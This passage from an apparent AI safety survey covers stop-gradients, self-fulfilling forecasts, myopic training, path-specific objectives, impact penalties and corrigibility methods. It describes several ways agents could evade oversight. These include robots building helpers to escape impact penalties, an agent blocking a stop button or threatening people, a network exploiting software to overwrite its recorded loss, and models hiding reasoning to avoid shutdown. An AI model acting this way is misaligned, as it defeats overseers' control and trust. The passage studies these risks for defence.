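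A stop-gradient on $y$ keeps only the first term. If learning then converges, it reaches a fixed point, where $x$ is the best reply to the reaction that $x$ produces. A Nash equilibrium has the same form, since each player's strategy is best given the others' strategies.

Ignoring the reaction can lead to a worse outcome, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If they crash, each loses 10, and if both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. In one equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.1. Swerving and going straight are then equally good, so neither driver gains by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed. But if the opponent knew a driver's strategy and adapted to it, the driver could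 gain 1 by always going straight, because the opponent would swerve.

### Why supervised learning ignores some of its influence

In supervised learning, training adjusts a network's answers towards the correct ones. Suppose a network can answer one question in a way that increases its error on that question by 0.1 but makes the next question easier, reducing its error there by 1. Manipulating the next question would reduce the total error by 0.9, but Demski argues that training does not favour it.

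Training on the first question weakens the parts of the network that caused the extra error. Training on the second strengthens whichever parts gave the good answer, whether or not they had made the question easy. Parts that did nothing to make it easy, which Demski compares to parasites, can therefore get the same credit without having been weakened on the first question, so the manipulative parts should tend to lose out. Manipulation could survive if the same parts both made the question easy and answered it, but Demski thinks this would be fragile. Long-horizon reinforcement learning differs because it passes the later gain back to the earlier answer.

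Rohin Shah suggested in the comments that the cause is most learning algorithms' assumption that each piece of data is an independent sample. An algorithm that assumes this cannot represent one answer affecting the next question. Demski replied that independence makes for clear examples but isn't essential. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and past accuracy, doesn't assume independence. It still doesn't favour a manipulative hypothesis, because it scores all hypotheses on the same data, and a competing hypothesis can predict the manipulated data just as well.

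This argument concerns what training rewards, but a trained model might still form goals that go beyond that. Shah also doubted that such limits would be practical, since they might handicap powerful systems too much.

### A forecast that influences its own event

Suppose a system publishes a probability $p$ for some event, and the event then happens with probability

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

The system's loss is the squared error, which is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not. When the event has probability $q$, the expected loss is

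$$L(p,q) = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

If $q$ is fixed, the best forecast is $p = q$. This makes the scoring method a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting its actual belief.

A learner that ignores its influence treats $q$ as fixed and moves $p$ towards it. If it starts at 0.9 and always adopts the probability it has just observed, its next forecasts are 0.74, 0.644 and 0.586, and they approach 0.5. The forecast is accurate at 0.5, since $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and the expected loss there is 0.25.

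A learner that uses its influence minimises the loss with $f(p)$ in place of $q$:

$$L(p, f(p)) = 0.2 + 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

| Forecast | Actual probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.248 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.200 |

The accurate forecast has the highest loss. The loss is lowest at 0 and 1, so the learner will predict that the event is impossible or certain, and be wrong a fifth of the time. The two learners also move in opposite directions from a forecast of 0.6. With the reaction held fixed, the derivative of the loss there is 0.08, which lowers the forecast towards 0.5. Including the reaction adds −0.12, and the total of −0.04 raises the forecast towards 1.

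Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this conflict is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report scores best in expectation), they construct a case with a single fixed point where another forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts to the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme. With squared error, even an honest forecaster has an expected loss of $q(1-q)$, which is smaller when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. A forecaster that can influence $q$ will therefore give up some accuracy to make the event more predictable.

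The error can be large even if the influence is modest. Oesterheld and colleagues find that for linear reactions with a slope of up to 0.5, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probability can be as large as half the slope. With $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p$, for example, the loss is $0.2 + 0.2p^2$, so the best-scoring forecast is 0, but the event then happens 20% of the time.

Changing the scoring rule is only a partial remedy. When there are two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, designers can choose a rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as they like. But such a rule must penalize the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained with it might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast's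 error arbitrarily small.

### The learning method matters

Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that ordinary training of a forecaster already contains a stop-gradient. The system makes a forecast, the event happens or doesn't, and training calculates how a different forecast would have scored against that outcome. This calculation treats the outcome as fixed, even though the forecast helped to cause it.

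Other ways of learning from the same loss take account of the forecast's influence on the outcome. A system could try many forecasts, record the average loss of each, and choose the one with the lowest. In the example, the average loss would be 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.2 for a forecast of 0 or 1. Treutlein and Hudson note that Q-learning would do this, as would policy gradients, which reinforce forecasts that have scored well.

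A one-step horizon therefore isn't equivalent to a stop-gradient. A self-fulfilling forecast is rewarded in the same step the system makes it, so a myopic Q-learner would still choose 0 or 1. The two methods have the same effect when an answer affects only later questions, but differ when it affects its own score. The barging agent exploited the same gap in myopic training when it charged down the short way in a single step.

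A prediction market can have much the same effect as a stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson consider a market whose published forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. In the example above, a trader with a weight of 1% who raises their forecast by 0.1 raises the event's probability by only 0.0006. Such a trader does best by being almost exactly accurate, and if every trader's weight is small, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point.

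### When there are several fixed points

In the example so far, the only fixed point is 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and the run then happens with probability

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate once published. A learner that ignores its influence settles at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above. It moves away from 0.6 because the slope of $f$ there is 1.225, so a small error in the forecast produces a larger change in the probability of a run. At 0.1 and 0.9 the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so errors shrink.

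Nothing in the method favours the outcome that is better for the bank or its customers. Two copies of the same system, with initial forecasts of 0.55 and 0.65, would end up with a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run, and both would be accurate. A system that uses its influence favours whichever outcome lowers its expected loss, regardless of the effect on the bank or its customers. Under squared error, its best forecast is 1, which leads to a run 94.6% of the time and an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 at either stable fixed point.

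Treutlein and Hudson consider the stop-gradient safer because its forecasts are accurate, so people can base decisions on them, and because the system doesn't select a fixed point to serve some goal. They would still prefer a system that forecasts only what it cannot influence. Their argument is strongest when there is only one fixed point and it is safe, but checking this requires knowing the curve $f$.

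Learning may also fail to converge. If people always did the opposite of what the system forecast, so that $f(p) = 1 - p$, a system that started at 0.9 and adopted each observed probability as its next forecast would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Small gradient steps would instead bring it to 0.5.

A trained system might also look for a fixed point while it is in use. Suppose it has learned from historical data, which it could not influence, to match its forecasts to its beliefs. It now predicts that publishing a forecast will change the event's probability. Treutlein and Hudson model this as a game between two parts of the system, one choosing a forecast to match the system's beliefs and the other updating those beliefs in response to the forecast. The only equilibria are fixed points. The system has no incentive to choose one fixed point over another, but the search is itself a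 kind of optimisation and could have harmful results.

### Whether this is path removal

The forecast affects the loss directly and through the event:

$$\text{forecast} \rightarrow \text{loss} \qquad\qquad \text{forecast} \rightarrow \text{event} \rightarrow \text{loss}$$

With a stop-gradient, each update ignores the path through the event. This is the same operation as a path-specific objective, with the event as the protected variable. The difference is in the value that each method substitutes. Let $p_t$ be the system's latest forecast and $\bar q$ a probability that does not depend on the system:

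$$\text{path-specific: } L(p, \bar q) \qquad\qquad \text{stop-gradient: } L(p, f(p_t))$$

During each update, the stop-gradient holds the world's reaction fixed at its response to the system's own last answer. Taylor's rule and decoupled approval also take their default from the system's current behaviour, and Treutlein and Hudson note the stop-gradient's connection to decoupled approval.

An independent default would make the forecasts less useful. Suppose an event would have a probability of 0.3 if nobody published a forecast, and designers train the system against that figure. The system learns to forecast 0.3, but publishing this raises the probability to 0.38, so the published forecast is too low. Oesterheld and colleagues report that most earlier work aimed to remove the forecast's influence, for example by having the system predict worlds it cannot affect.

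With the moving default, forecasts become accurate, but the system's influence can build up over many updates. In the bank example, a forecast of 0.65 produces a run with probability 0.66. The next forecast is slightly higher, which makes a run slightly more likely, and this repeats until the forecast reaches 0.9. Training has then made a run very likely, even though no single update rewarded the system for causing one. The stop-gradient performs the shared operation at each update, but it doesn't keep the protected variable independent of the system over the course of training.

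One response to Demski's post describes myopic and stop-gradient agents as duals. The myopic agent chooses its next step as though the world's reaction will stay the same, but the reaction then changes. The stop-gradient agent chooses its next step expecting the reaction to change, but it stays the same. In the first forecasting example, suppose the current forecast is 0.6 and the event's probability is 0.56. The agent described as myopic lowers its forecast towards 0.56. The agent described as stop-gradient moves towards 1, expecting the probability to rise to 0.8. If it forecast 1 and the probability stayed at 0.56, its expected loss would be 0.44, compared with about 0.25 for an accurate forecast.

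The two rules are distinct, but their labels are confusing. With JAX's stop-gradient instruction, the learner ignores the reaction when it chooses a step, but the reaction still happens. The response calls this rule myopic. The other rule removes no incentive, because the agent still tries to influence the world but fails.

### How an outer loop restores the incentive

A stop-gradient changes how a system learns from its loss but leaves the loss unchanged. In the first forecasting example, a forecast of 0.9 still has a lower expected loss than a forecast of 0.5. So anyone who trains several forecasters separately and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss will tend to keep one that distorts the event.

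Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. They call an incentive to cause this shift *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it given enough training. They built two small tests in which a learner can do better by shifting its data, although the designers don't want it to.

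One is a supervised test with two random targets. Both average 0, so predicting 0 for each minimizes the expected squared error at the current step. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other target loses all its randomness at the next step. This prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current expected error but removes the other target's variance from the error at the next step.

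The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by 0.5 at the present step and lowers it by 1 at the next. The agent's discount factor is 0, so it should defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because its cooperation, though harmless here, shows that it is sacrificing present reward to improve its future situation.

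With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, an outer loop replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, including what they have learned, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The loop ranked learners by their performance on the last step of each $T$-step interval. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed, although the reward and the short-sighted inner training had not changed.

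Each learner had its own copy of the environment, so a learner that improved its future situation kept the benefit and scored better when the outer loop compared learners. Demski's parasites had no such advantage within a single network, because every part of the network faced the same easy question.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, makes the benefit available to other learners again. It rotates $N$ learners through $N$ copies of the environment, moving each to a new copy after every step. If $N$ is larger than $T$, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. A learner that cooperates therefore helps whichever learner arrives next and gains no advantage over it. In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, except mainly in small populations with short intervals between selections. With 10 learners and selection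 after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Selection after every step also revealed the incentive, even though it should be as short-sighted as the inner training. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. At the next step, the new copy earns 0.5, but the original defector earns −0.5 because of its own earlier defection. The outer loop then copies the new defector over the original. The two defectors keep replacing each other in this way, while the other three agents go on cooperating.

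The cause here is a correlation between an agent's current and past actions. To isolate it, Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. It estimated each action's value from the average reward that had followed, and it tended to cooperate after it had just cooperated, when rewards are higher. This happened only with a particular starting state and one artificial memory of defecting. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. The result still shows that setting the discount factor to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour. With context swapping, the agent never learned to cooperate most of the time.

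They then tried a simulated news recommender. As in Farquhar and colleagues' test of frozen preferences, the recommender's choices affect users' interests and how often they return. They trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks and ran 20 trials with and without an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more change above 60% accuracy and less change below it.

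Context swapping didn't reduce the shift in this simulation, and it made learning worse when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because the copies of the environment become different from one another, so a recommender that suits one audience may not suit the next. In the two small tests, every copy followed the same simple rules and had the same best behaviour.

Context swapping would not stop self-fulfilling forecasts either. A forecaster that predicts 0.9 lowers its own loss on the same question before it moves to another copy of the environment, so the outer loop would still favour it.

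## Influence that remains after a path is removed

Stop-gradients and path-specific objectives change what an agent gets credit for, but the agent's actions still have all their effects on the world. If the proposals share a mechanism, these remaining effects should cause similar problems for each.

### Effects nobody aims at

Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable, one that side effects are unlikely to harm, to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling and even being used as a mallet. They draw a parallel with software that makes people type "Delete my repo" before it erases their work, a safeguard against accidents but not against an attacker. Path removal suits variables with this kind of protection, because an agent with no incentive to attack can harm them only by accident.

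The researchers also used their recommender simulation to test stability, with three defaults for users' preferences. The first held preferences at their starting values, the second used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and the third assumed that each user's favourite topic gains a little at every step. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts with little loss of accuracy, though the random-recommendation default did slightly better. Each added less than 15% to training time. Users' loyalty changed about as much as before, as the researchers intended. Context swapping caused less drift early on but more by the end.

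Even a system that picked articles at random caused some drift, but an accurate system can move a user's interests further. Suppose, for example, that a user's interest is 60% in football and 40% in cookery, and each article shifts a tenth of the user's interest in the other topic to its own topic. A recommender that scores clicks with frozen preferences always picks football, and after ten articles the user's interest in football is 86%. Choosing articles by coin toss would have left it at about 53% on average. The recommender caused the larger shift even though it had no incentive to do so.

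A single case of harm from ordinary behaviour shows that a variable is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues say stability seems hard to prove. They think stability might be a reasonable assumption for reward programs, which designers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. But the assumption would fail for political preferences if the articles a user found most interesting would also radicalise them.

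Other designs that remove paths have the same weakness. A one-step agent will take the route that knocks someone into the river if that route gives more immediate reward. The forecaster with a stop-gradient made a bank run more likely, even though it got no credit for doing so. Impact penalties count such effects, and an overseer who foresees them can disapprove.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also counts accidental side effects as incentives for influence. It notes that treating them as more innocuous assumes stability. The football example supports this broader definition because the shift is systematic and predictable, even though the recommender gains nothing from it.

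### Manipulation through a correlated variable

An agent can also behave as though it were manipulating a variable that designers have removed from its objective. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) makes this argument against a design by Carey and colleagues, in which a recommender predicts clicks from users' original opinions.

One example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. A new player loses to a stronger opponent who carries an expensive item, concludes that the opponent won because of the item, and buys it. To remove the system's incentive to influence players this way, designers have it predict purchases using the player's original ranking of the items, with everything else unchanged.

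This works if the choice is between two equally good swords, a cheap one and a flashy, expensive one. The player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent carries, so the two matches differ only in their effect on the ranking. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheap sword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy one.

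If an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword, a player who sees a mace in action also starts to learn how to fight with one, so the ranking and the player's knowledge change together. The prices in the table are invented.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | sword fighting | original | 5 |
| Mace | mace fighting | favours the mace | 20 |
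| Mace, with the original ranking substituted | mace fighting | original | 5 or 20? |

No player ever has the combination in the last row, so the system has no data on what such a player would buy. Two theories fit the data it does have perfectly. If the system has learned that rankings drive purchases, it predicts 5 and the design works. If it has learned that knowledge drives purchases, it predicts 20 and keeps matching new players against maces.

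Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem to be common when two variables have *mutual information*, meaning that you can learn something about one from the other. More data may help, but it can also produce strange results. Suppose the only players in the last row are artists who buy the mace for its looks and ignore its power. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what artists do.

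This problem differs from the recanting witness. If the match affects knowledge and ranking separately, designers could address the problem with an experiment, such as teaching mace fighting in a tutorial that does not change the ranking. If knowledge also affects the ranking, then knowledge is a recanting witness too, and experiments would not generally be enough.

Carey and colleagues agreed, in the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, that a variable isn't safe from influence just because the agent has no control incentive over it, especially if the variable is correlated with utility. The concept captures only an agent's instrumental goals, which is why they had added "instrumental" to its name. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

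The player's ranking changes in both cases, and which description fits depends on what actually drives purchases. If knowledge drives them, the path-specific objective itself favours the mace, and the changed ranking is a by-product. If purchases depend on rankings instead, the system has estimated its objective wrongly and benefits from the manipulation that designers meant to prevent.

A penalty on changes in players' rankings would discourage the mace match under either theory, but designers would have to measure the rankings. A one-step horizon wouldn't help if the purchase and the match happened in the same step.

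### Direct and indirect incentives

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes designs similar to the one Armstrong and Gorman criticise. In a comment on their post, Holtman gives an example where the method helps. A website suggests five posts in turn, and a visitor who doesn't click a link leaves. Visitors have a 50% chance of clicking on a cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

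| Five posts about | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary system shows panda posts, while one that ignores its effect on opinions shows cat posts. Holtman added that if every available post changes people's opinions, the system will change them whichever one it shows.

Holtman's agents find the best action in a "planning world", a model that designers have deliberately made inaccurate, and then take that action in the real world. For an agent with a stop button, pressing the button doesn't stop the agent in the planning world. This removes what Holtman calls the agent's *direct incentive* to keep people from pressing it.

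An *indirect incentive* can remain. For example, an agent that makes paperclips might consider threatening people until they help. The people in the planning world may still believe the button works, so they are more likely to give in if the agent blocks access to it first. The agent might then do the same in the real world. Holtman suggests that overseers watch for this, and notes that the agent has no reason to try it if it predicts they will always reach the button in time.

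In a causal diagram, this design removes the path from the button through the agent's ability to act, but leaves a path through other people's decisions. As with the frozen preference model, designers could remove that second path by also using the substituted value to predict people's reactions.

### Helpers

Some impact penalties measure what one agent can do, so another system could still act for it. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a post by Armstrong, gives an example. A robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the way would give it the power to teleport, which the designers don't want it to have, so they use attainable utility preservation with an auxiliary reward for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting.

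If the robot is $k$ steps from the nearest alcove and the reward is 1, it can attain an auxiliary value of $\gamma^{k+1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this value is 0.729 at two steps and 0.81 at one, so moving from two steps away to one incurs a penalty of 0.081 times the penalty weight. If the weight is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two steps from an alcove.

The robot can also build a second robot from nearby parts. The first robot's distance from an alcove doesn't change while it builds, so it receives no penalty. The second robot then enters an alcove and teleports to the blue button, while the first robot does nothing.

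The penalty depends on how much auxiliary reward the first robot could obtain if it switched to pursuing that reward. The robot can exploit this by programming the helper to keep that amount unchanged if the switch happens, and to act without restriction otherwise. The switch never happens, so the programming never restricts the helper.

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, works out how far helpers can defeat different penalties.

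| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | defeated | holds |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | defeated | holds |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | defeated | mostly defeated |

If an agent does nothing after building a helper, it matches the stepwise baseline, so its penalty is zero whatever the helper does. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never built the helper.

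A penalty on gains still restricts the helper a little under the inaction baseline. In a version of the example where a robot can walk to the red button, the first robot incurs a penalty for going near the button, because it could then press it quickly. The helper can walk past without a penalty but mustn't press the button. The penalty therefore limits what the helper actually does, rather than what the agent is able to do.

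A penalty on losses is harder to avoid. If the first robot gives its only pair of legs to the helper, the first robot can no longer reach the red button and is penalized, unless the helper will go there on its orders.

An agent can exploit this weakness without a helper. If it can prevent itself from turning while it walks, it can pass the red button without ever being able to reach it. More generally, Armstrong argues that an agent can lower any penalty based on its possible future actions by restricting those actions.

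To include the helper's abilities in the penalty, designers would need to define a helper. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling in the right direction could serve as one, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it chose to go elsewhere.

In a comment on the *Appendix*, Turner agreed that an agent can make a formal measure of its power diverge from its actual power, and called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. A commenter on Armstrong's longer post thought the penalty failed because it didn't distinguish helpers from people, and that robust measures would need to include details of the environment. Turner disagreed, saying simple measures already scaled well to complex environments. But the SafeLife experiments, the main evidence for such scaling, did not test whether agents would build helpers.

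One suggested fix is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary reward. To keep the penalty low, a helper would then also have to keep the agent that built it bad at the task. With the stepwise baseline, however, the agent can still do nothing while the helper completes the task. The change also stops the penalty from protecting things unrelated to the task.

When designers know all the agents in advance, they can penalise them together. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024), a central process monitors a group of agents and gives them a joint penalty for side effects. Designers supply the penalty function or learn it from human feedback. If one of the agents later built a helper, that helper would not automatically belong to the group.

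Path-specific objectives handle part of the problem better, because an agent gets no credit for changes its helper makes to the delicate state. But the agent has no particular reason to give the helper the same restriction. Holtman expects an agent with a stop button to leave such safeguards out of any agent it builds, because they wouldn't help it earn reward. Holtman also describes the general problem of stopping such agents as unsolved. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise criticises utility indifference because it doesn't ensure that new agents inherit their creator's safety properties.

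An agent with a one-step horizon gets no credit for building a helper whose results come in later steps. But if launching the helper and waiting for its result count as one step, the helper can carry out a long plan within the agent's horizon. An overseer deciding whether to approve the launch would have to foresee that plan.

A related problem arises with forecasting systems. Holtman describes one that predicts what would happen if its screen stayed blank, so that it can't gain by influencing its readers. If people facing a blank screen would consult a second forecasting system, the first system's prediction depends on the second system's output, which makes the prediction harder to interpret.

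### Choosing what to protect

Path removal protects only what designers specify. One of Holtman's agents has a terminal through which people can correct its reward function. Its planning world makes it indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it still has an incentive to turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and keep cheaper scrap metal nearby.

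Designers also need a causal graph, and Farquhar and colleagues note that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. Some variables, such as a person's beliefs, are hard to observe. Deciding which ones count as delicate is partly a moral choice. In Armstrong and Gorman's example, designers must also specify what else there is before "everything else unchanged" has a clear meaning.

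Several proposals avoid a list of protected variables, but each needs something in its place.

| Proposal | Must designers list variables? | What else they must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | yes | a causal graph and a default |
| Stop-gradient | yes, the quantities to hold fixed | a learning method that respects the instruction |
| Relative reachability | no | a set of possible states, a baseline and a weight |
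| Attainable utility preservation | no | auxiliary rewards, a baseline and a weight |
| Overman and Bayati's penalty | no | an overseer's scores, a safe default action and a way to observe violations |
| Myopic training | no | steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable harm |
| Approval | no | an overseer who can recognise harm in advance |

Choosing these substitutes can bring back the original problem. For example, a reachability penalty does not apply to anything its description of states leaves out, so designers still have to decide what to include.

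Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to discourage actions that prevent people from correcting an agent or shutting it down, without listing each one. Designers cannot list them all, because there may be too many and the agent may notice some that people have missed. Making the agent myopic isn't enough if its immediate reward is an estimate of each action's long-term value. Actions that prevent correction would still score well, and the agent would now value them for their own sake.

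Hudson's method lets the agent refuse, without penalty, corrections that arrive through an official channel, so it has no reason to give anything up to prevent them in another way. The method scores each action at the value it would have if the agent refused, whether or not the agent does. Accepting and refusing therefore score the same, and a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting breaks the tie.

In one of Hudson's examples, an agent on its way to a target may receive a request to shut down. It can detour to press a button that blocks such requests. The values in the table are invented.

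| Action | Original value | Value after Hudson's method |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10 + $\delta$ |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9 + $\delta$ |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts any request to shut down. The method is another use of substitution because it scores every action as though no correction would take effect. It worked in grid worlds, and when Hudson put a version of it into language models' prompts, the models became much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid a shutdown.

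Designers using this method have to specify only the official channel, but they must also ensure that every way of disrupting it lowers the agent's score at least slightly. Otherwise, the agent could disable the channel and score as well as if it had left it alone. To extend the protection to helpers, Hudson assumes that designers know which actions would create an agent that lacks it.

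## Whether a trained model inherits the limits of its training objective

The results on control incentives describe an agent that is optimal for the objective its designers chose. Designers can calculate what such an agent would do in a small grid world, but they can only train a language model until it scores well, and a model can score well on an objective without adopting it as a goal. It therefore matters where a design cuts the agent's influence.

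| Where the cut is made | In the barging task | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | reward for the ice cream doesn't reinforce the earlier push | what the network learns from that signal |
| Planning objective | the agent knows a push would clear the path, but scores plans as though it would not | the agent choosing its actions by this objective |
| The agent's own model | the agent plans in a model where pushing doesn't move the person | the agent planning with this model |

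MONA, decoupled approval and stop-gradients all act on the training signal. The path-specific objective restricts what an agent plans for, and Holtman's planning worlds restrict the model it plans with. An optimal agent makes the same choice whether the restriction is on its objective or its model.

If designers program the agent to plan in one of these ways, it doesn't have to learn the restriction. Overman and Bayati's penalty has this advantage because a formula applies it each time the agent acts, although trained models supply the scores in the formula. Designs that rely on training protect a variable only to the extent that the network has learned to leave it alone.

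### Training objectives and learned goals

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, distinguishes collecting reward from pursuing it. If an agent gets reward for eating pizza, Turner calls it a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers the reward to the pizza when it can have only one. An agent could therefore collect a lot of reward in training by eating pizza without being a reward optimizer.

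In *Partial Agency*, Demski makes a similar point about restrictions: a selection process that neither rewards nor penalizes the use of some channel of influence can still produce agents that use it. In the barging task, for example, the path-specific objective doesn't discourage a pointless push unless delay is penalized. Without that penalty, a network that already tended to push people would score no worse for doing so, and training would not remove the tendency.

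Demski also names an exception to his argument that manipulative parts of a network lose out to parts that share the benefit. The exception is an *inner optimizer*, a structure within the network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Few other parts could exploit what an inner optimizer set up, so it would get most of the credit. It could also have longer-term values but give short-sighted answers throughout training, in which case training would not correct those values.

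One commenter suggested that learning might favour such structures because a goal without odd omissions is simpler to represent. Demski replied that manipulators should eventually lose if training penalises manipulation, but agreed that they might be common in practice.

Impact penalties have the same weakness when designers apply them through training. A network penalised for breaking vases might learn to protect vases, or to avoid breaking them only when a penalty seems likely. The gap between the training objective and the learned goal therefore affects both designs that remove a path and designs that add one.

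### A network that cares about its recorded loss

In the comments on Demski's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai described how supervised learning could produce a harmful goal. Suppose a network learns to aim for a low number in the memory location that stores its loss. During training, the easiest way to lower that number is to answer questions well. A more capable network might find an answer that exploits a flaw in the software reading it, and use this to take over the computer and overwrite the number.

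A one-step horizon would not prevent this, because the whole attack fits in one answer. A stop-gradient would keep training from reinforcing changes to the record, but the network could have learned the goal from ordinary good answers. Demski agreed that training that discourages manipulating later questions doesn't necessarily discourage manipulating the present one.

Another participant thought this goal unlikely, because training should favour goals that are simple to state in terms of a network's inputs. Evolution, for example, gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA, which they could pursue only with a complicated model of the world. Wei Dai answered that, on sufficiently varied data, a network with a simpler goal would score worse than one that aims to minimise the recorded loss, so enough training might still favour the latter. Errors in the data would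 also favour it, since a network that aims for the truth scores worse whenever the stored answer is wrong.

The goal might also change after training. A third commenter imagined a network that starts out aiming for accurate answers, learns about its own hardware, and notices that accurate answers always match what a certain memory location contains. Its goal might then shift from the answers to the memory location.

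### What a short horizon might teach

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) sets out several goals that could lead a model to perform well in training.

| Learned goal | How the model treats a sacrifice now for a later gain |
|---|---|
| High return on the current action | refuses, unless the later gain counts towards that action's return |
| High reward over the whole episode | accepts if the episode's reward rises |
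| Being the model that developers deploy | accepts if this helps it stay in use |
| A long-term aim, with high scores as a means | accepts if this serves the aim |
| A mixture of narrower drives | depends on the mixture |

If training gives one undiscounted reward at the end of an episode, a model that seeks the return on each action behaves just like one that seeks reward over the whole episode. Under MONA the two behave differently, because each action gets its own return. Redwood Research concludes that MONA favours the more short-sighted goal but doesn't guarantee it, and could produce a mixture of drives instead.

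The essay gives a reason to expect a trained model's goal to be fairly short-sighted. A model with a long-term aim must also reason that it should score well only while doing so serves that aim. Training never uses this condition, so it may weaken. But a model might acquire a small long-term aim by accident, and that aim could prevail when the model reflects on its goals, because a model that wants immediate reward has little reason to preserve that desire.

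Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that this might need to happen only once. If one deployed copy developed an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, the goal could spread to other copies through persistent memory or shared context. Testing the model right after training would not detect this.

Inheriting the short horizon would also be a problem, because a model that optimizes only for results people can check soon has little incentive to forecast the distant future well. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes asking the model to predict its own next forecast, rewarding it for accuracy once it makes that forecast, and using the real outcome only at the last step. Like value iteration, this carries information from the final outcome back one step at a time, so it links the current forecast to the distant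 outcome again.

### Short-sighted goals and uncertainty about time

A model could have a short-sighted goal and still act for the benefit of its later self. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) shows this with a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 now and −10 in the next episode. A short-sighted agent should press it. The designers want the agent to press because an agent that refrains is giving up reward now for more later, as a deceptive model would if it behaved well in training to gain an advantage afterwards.

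Now suppose that pressing instead takes 10 from every agent acting after step 1,000, and that the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it thinks there is a probability $p$ that the present step is after step 1,000, pressing is worth

$$1 - 10p$$

The agent refrains whenever $p$ is above 0.1. It still cares only about the present step, but it doesn't know when the present is.

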